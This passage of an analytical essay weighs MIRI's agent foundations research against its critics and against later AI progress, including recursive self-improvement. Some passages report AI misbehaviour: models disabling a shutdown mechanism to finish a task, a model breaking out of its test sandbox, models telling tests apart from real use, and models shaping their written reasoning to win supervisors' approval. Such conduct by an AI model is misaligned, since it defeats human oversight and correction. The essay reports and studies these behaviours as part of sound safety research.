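Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy, summarizing the advisers' discussion, compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the approach could be very valuable if pursued effectively.

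The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and deep learning is the basis of today's strongest systems. Whether these systems are transformative yet is debatable, but deep learning producing transformative AI within the 20 years looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

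Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception to the otherwise lukewarm reviews. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer calls it an important milestone and estimates that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer adds that nobody had yet used the method on a real self-updating program. Soares had predicted only a 10% chance that outside reviewers would rate this paper "good". One of the advisers found it impressive but doubted that it mattered for safety, because future agents would probably rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

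The papers on logical uncertainty did worse. One gives a method for predicting the results of computations that may take a very long time. An outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks. That reviewer also found gaps in the proofs, which Taylor later filled. A second paper, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, has an algorithm with doubly exponential running time. An algorithm that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, needs about four billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

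An adviser made the more basic objection that the second paper's guarantees concern how strong a reasoner eventually becomes, not how safe it is. A reasoner that never learns a particular pattern may be perfectly safe if it stays suitably unsure. A reasoner that meets the paper's standard could still be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computation.

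The adviser preferred research on real learning methods and gave the example of Q-learning, which tends to overestimate how good its options are. Suppose two moves are both worth 5, and the program's estimate of each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The program uses the higher estimate, which is 6 three times out of four, so the estimate it uses averages 5.5. A later method, double Q-learning, chooses a move with one set of estimates and calculates its value with another, which brings the average back to 5. Researchers then used it to improve deep learning systems.

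Soares agreed that this was good research, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. He also conceded that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling on its own, and said their value lay in the conflict between them, which led to logical induction. The outside reviewers had seen the two papers but not logical induction.

He traced most of the dispute to two deeper disagreements. He thought aligning smarter-than-human systems would be harder without a principled understanding of how they reason, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of powerful AI came first. The second belief is easier to check against later events.

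### What the foundation did next

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on a single grant of $500,000. It gave the money partly because it was unsure of its own judgment, and partly because MIRI had explained the alignment problem when few others were writing about it. But it worried that MIRI had very little practical experience with machine learning.

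Open Philanthropy increased its support the next year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announces $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. The foundation now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, but its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical.

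Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI larger grants, but these are weak evidence that it had changed its mind. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a grant of $2,652,500, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750. Both times it saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount. In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and communications ahead of research.

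### Dewey's estimates and his alternative

Dewey explained the foundation's doubts about highly reliable agent design in his 2017 essay, the one with the four-step version of MIRI's case. He also gave numbers:

| Dewey's estimate | What it means |
|---|---|
| 25%, with a question mark | The theory will apply to advanced AI systems |
| About 20% | If the theory became mature and people did relatively little other alignment research, it would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible |
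| 75%, with a question mark | Other research, especially teaching AI to reason from human examples, is more promising |
| About 10% | Mature theory would significantly help, taking into account the other research people are likely to do |

The 20% and 10% figures assume that researchers succeed in developing the theory. Dewey considered the 10% figure the relevant one for decisions. It was high enough for him to want some of this work to continue, since few other people would do or fund it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size.

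He was doubtful mainly because he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the faults of a real AI system. AIXI, an idealised agent, was the obvious candidate, but two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him only that it inspired them. He said he would be more hopeful if someone applied such a theory to existing systems.

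Dewey also thought a promising theory would have won more supporters among AI researchers. His own essay shows why a lack of supporters is imperfect evidence against a theory. He believed MIRI had made very significant progress in philosophical decision theory, even though few professional philosophers had taken up its ideas, and he attributed their low uptake to social dynamics and poor communication.

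Dewey preferred an approach that drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system to reason the way people do, using examples of human reasoning and people's approval of the system's own steps. Suppose a hospital asks such a system to cut costs. People would approve the step "stop ordering the same test twice" but not "stop treating expensive patients". The system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It should also ask for help in unfamiliar situations or when it is unsure what people would approve of.

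Christiano argued that such a system would not need a perfect model of human judgment, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they do not want to be killed. In his view, a system that starts out roughly right will ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, which helps it correct its remaining errors.

This does not explain how people could judge reasoning far beyond their own. Dewey admitted that learned rules might be much harder to keep aligned in a system far more powerful than people, and that little work had been done on the question. He expected missing theory to cause some visible failures in earlier systems, giving researchers time to respond, but accepted that other failures would appear only in very capable systems.

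Today's companies have tried only part of this approach. Their models learn from human writing and human ratings. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how, after the first stage of learning from text, reinforcement learning teaches them skills such as solving science problems and writing code. If the reward depends only on a correct answer, nobody has approved the steps that led to it.

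People can also approve only the reasoning they see. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment that tested how well four models followed instructions about what to write in their reasoning. After a little extra training, the models' average score on new kinds of task rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but a model that controls its written reasoning could show its supervisors steps they would approve.

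Soares replied to Dewey that AIXI was a poor example of what basic theory can do because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through a tree of moves. It therefore added little for someone who knew those ideas. He preferred his usual examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He argued that basic theory often shows people which formal tools suit a problem and whether they are making progress.

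Machine learning has a simple case of this. To stop a model from fitting accidents in its data, engineers often make it minimise

error + λ × (sum of its squared weights)

where the weights are the adjustable numbers in the model and λ sets the size of the penalty. Under standard assumptions, Bayes' rule gives the same answer to someone who believed from the start that weights near zero were most likely. A larger λ corresponds to a stronger belief. The theory explains what the penalty assumes and when it might be a bad idea. But engineers can also find a good λ by trying several values, so the example supports the claim that theory is useful better than the claim that it has to come first.

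### Reasoning that designers do not understand

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, explained the research differently from Dewey. Her LessWrong post on its key motivations (noted in MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter*, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Designers understand the top-level reasoning, which follows algorithms they know well. Top-level reasoning can produce subsystem reasoning, which designers do not understand by default. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible moves in a way its designers understand, but its trained network uses subsystem reasoning to suggest good moves.

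Taylor's argument concerns "consequentialist" reasoning, which chooses actions by predicting what they will lead to:

1. The first AI systems able to change the course of the world will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. Ordinary AI development will not produce this reasoning at the top level.
3. The systems will therefore do it in subsystems.
4. Such a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
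5. Ordinary development will therefore lead to catastrophe.

MIRI's remedy was to discover the principles of good reasoning and build AI on them, so that designers could follow the important reasoning. Taylor said people could instead do the planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, or learn to align a messy system whose best reasoning is in a subsystem, as Christiano aimed to do. She conceded that MIRI's choice of topics such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

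Soares thought people could build a capable system without understanding good reasoning, and wrote that he would be less worried if that understanding were required. He thought good reasoning had a short description, and that people who knew that description could put the reasoning in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". One commenter instead expected that whatever a trained network learned would be a collection of tricks with no simple, complete description.

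Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to the post, was most sceptical about the first step. He thought the first systems with such influence might be good at predicting consequences only in certain areas, as AlphaGo predicts moves in Go but not events in the physical world. He also suggested that no single system might ever be able to change the world alone. A reply conceded that the idea of one decisive act makes sense mostly if one project gets far ahead. Taylor's argument therefore relies more than the agenda does on the one-winner part of the single-system premise. The reply added that many systems with bad goals could still be dangerous if they found ways to cooperate.

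MIRI was largely right about the second step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness what comes out of a "much simpler and less interpretable process" rather than design AI's abilities from scratch. That process is training a model to predict a very large body of data. The training method is top-level reasoning in Taylor's sense, but most of the model's abilities are in the network that training produces, which is the outcome Soares and Fallenstein had feared.

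The same fact counts against Soares's hope that basic research could change what kind of powerful AI came first. MIRI was a small institute, so its failure to redirect the industry does not show that nobody could have. But theory developed after the industry has settled on a method has to work with that method.

The fourth step has held up less well. Language models usually do what their users mean, which would be surprising if their goals were close to random. But they also sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, so training does not reliably give them the goals their makers intended. A defender can say that Taylor was writing about far more capable systems, but the models available for testing only partly support her expectation that goals would go wrong by default.

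### Four arguments for the same research

Some of the dispute continued because critics and defenders had different arguments in mind. Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four of these arguments in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. The last column of the table lists what might count against each one.

| Argument | Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research is of some use for safety, though other work may be better | Safety researchers find no use for the results, or the results mainly make AI more capable |
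| Deconfusion | People have to become less confused about agency, even if they never find an exact theory | Developers align very capable systems while still confused, or other research removes the confusion |
| Precise specification | An exact theory will let people build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Good reasoning has no compact theory, or systems built from the theory arrive too late |
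| Prediction | An exact theory will let people predict roughly how any agent will behave | The theory predicts trained models no better than ordinary tests do |

The claim that the research is incidentally useful is the easiest to defend, because it does not depend on the research coming first. Wei Dai made this kind of argument for decision theory, which he thought could reveal ways for AI to fail. But he also worried that such research would speed up AI development more than safety work, and cited this as a reason he stopped doing it.

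People at MIRI mostly argued for deconfusion, as Bensinger did when he compared decision theory to the law of gravity. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that there are too many steps between a loose theory of agents and a real system. The theory has to yield a true claim about machine learning, and that claim has to remain true of much more powerful AI. If each step has a 70% chance of holding, there is about a 50% chance that both hold. Richard Ngo, another researcher, thought that work on machine learning or cognitive psychology could clear up the same confusions.

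Later events have weakened the case for precise specification most. Rice and Manheim point out that a theory is no use for building the first very powerful AI if somebody has already built it another way. Companies have not finished building such an AI, but they are far ahead of anyone trying to build a general reasoner from a theory of rationality.

Prediction is more ambitious than precise specification, because the theory has to work for systems that other people build. According to Rice and Manheim, precise specification needs a theory that makes at least one advanced system understandable, while prediction needs a theory that does so for every system. They found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although critics such as Dewey seemed to think MIRI did. The researcher John Wentworth does argue for it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists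 predict the behaviour of a gas without following every molecule.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none. A theory of agents would therefore have to be limited to rough predictions or to certain kinds of agent.

Rice and Manheim combine the arguments in a formula. With A for deconfusion, B for precise specification and C for prediction, the agenda is promising if

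(AI safety matters) and (safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed) and (A or B or C)

The whole formula fails if safety research on machine learning is likely to succeed, whereas refuting B alone does not refute the agenda, because A or C might still be true. Dewey's argument for learning from people challenges the condition that such research is not likely to succeed, which is why it weakened the agenda more than his complaints about AIXI did. That condition is stricter than most people's views, though. Rice and Manheim report wide agreement that people should pursue several approaches together.

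Research from 2025 and 2026 has begun to connect the theory of agents with trained models, though it has used the agenda's questions more than its theorems. Schlatter and colleagues tested language models for resistance to shutdown, a danger that MIRI's researchers had derived from simple assumptions about goals before such models existed. This is a modest success for deconfusion, since people knew from the concept what to look for. But the test did not require utility indifference or any other formal result. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* cites the Löbian obstacle, but mainly as a warning against demanding proof. The case that theory can predict faults would be much stronger if a theorem about agents revealed one in a trained model before testers had found it.

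### Many releases from rival companies

AI development has differed from Yudkowsky's local case, in which a few secretive projects do not exchange improvements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 models that OpenAI alone has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. When OpenAI published these measurements, Kaplan responded with a similar curve for its rival Anthropic.

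Developers have also used what they learned from one model to improve the next. Help Net Security reported less "sandbox-breaking behavior" in Claude Mythos 5.2, meaning it went outside a closed test environment less often. In 2013, Karnofsky expected this kind of correction.

Some faults do not shrink from one release to the next. Anthropic's audits found more unspoken awareness of being tested in Mythos 5.2 than in Mythos 5.1. Based on a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests, METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often detect that an environment looks fake or that a task is a trap. This trend matters more than most because it makes it harder to know whether the other faults have really diminished.

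AI has also begun to speed up the work of building AI. In July 2026, according to METR, Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before they had AI. Their research is not eight times as fast, because people write more code when it takes less effort, and some of the extra code is less valuable. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic could do.

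OpenAI's measurements are harder to interpret. They show log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain find that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

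People would expect an acceleration like this if AI were improving AI, but it could have other causes. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, only that other explanations have to be more convincing than this one. The figures for code are therefore better evidence than the change in perplexity that AI helps with AI research. The change in perplexity still shows how suddenly progress can speed up, whatever the cause.

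### Whether the decisive step lies ahead

Some people could take this record as a refutation of Yudkowsky's premise that self-improving AI would lead to a single system that settles the outcome, since no system has done so. Companies released imperfect models, found faults in them and trained better ones, so nobody had to get the first design right. On this reading, Yudkowsky was right that AI would contribute to its own improvement, but people still decide what to train and what to release.

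Others can reply that the premise concerns a system that can keep improving without people, not systems like these, and that such a system may still be coming. Kaplan thinks the danger is real, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" while people remain so uncertain about alignment. A METR note describes a simple model by Kwa that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

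A small calculation shows why the last part of automation could matter most. Suppose AI does a share s of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. That is twice as fast if AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. Experiments take time and computing power, so the real gains would be smaller. But the pattern means that a modest speed-up today is compatible with a very large one later.

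Faster progress could also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies' systems improve at the same rate, and one company is three months ahead. If ability, measured on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's system is about 19% better. If it doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's system eight times as good.

These calculations show that the second reading is possible but not that it is likely. METR's note on the economics of self-improvement leaves open whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, which is what Yudkowsky was asking with his factor k. Another weakness of the second reading is that its defenders can keep postponing the decisive step. Their case would be stronger if they said in advance what they expect to see as AI takes over more of the research, such as a leading company pulling away from its rivals or developers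 finding fewer of a model's faults before release. The single-system premise will be much harder to defend if AI's share of the work rises from half to nine tenths while the companies stay close together and each new model still corrects the faults of the one before.
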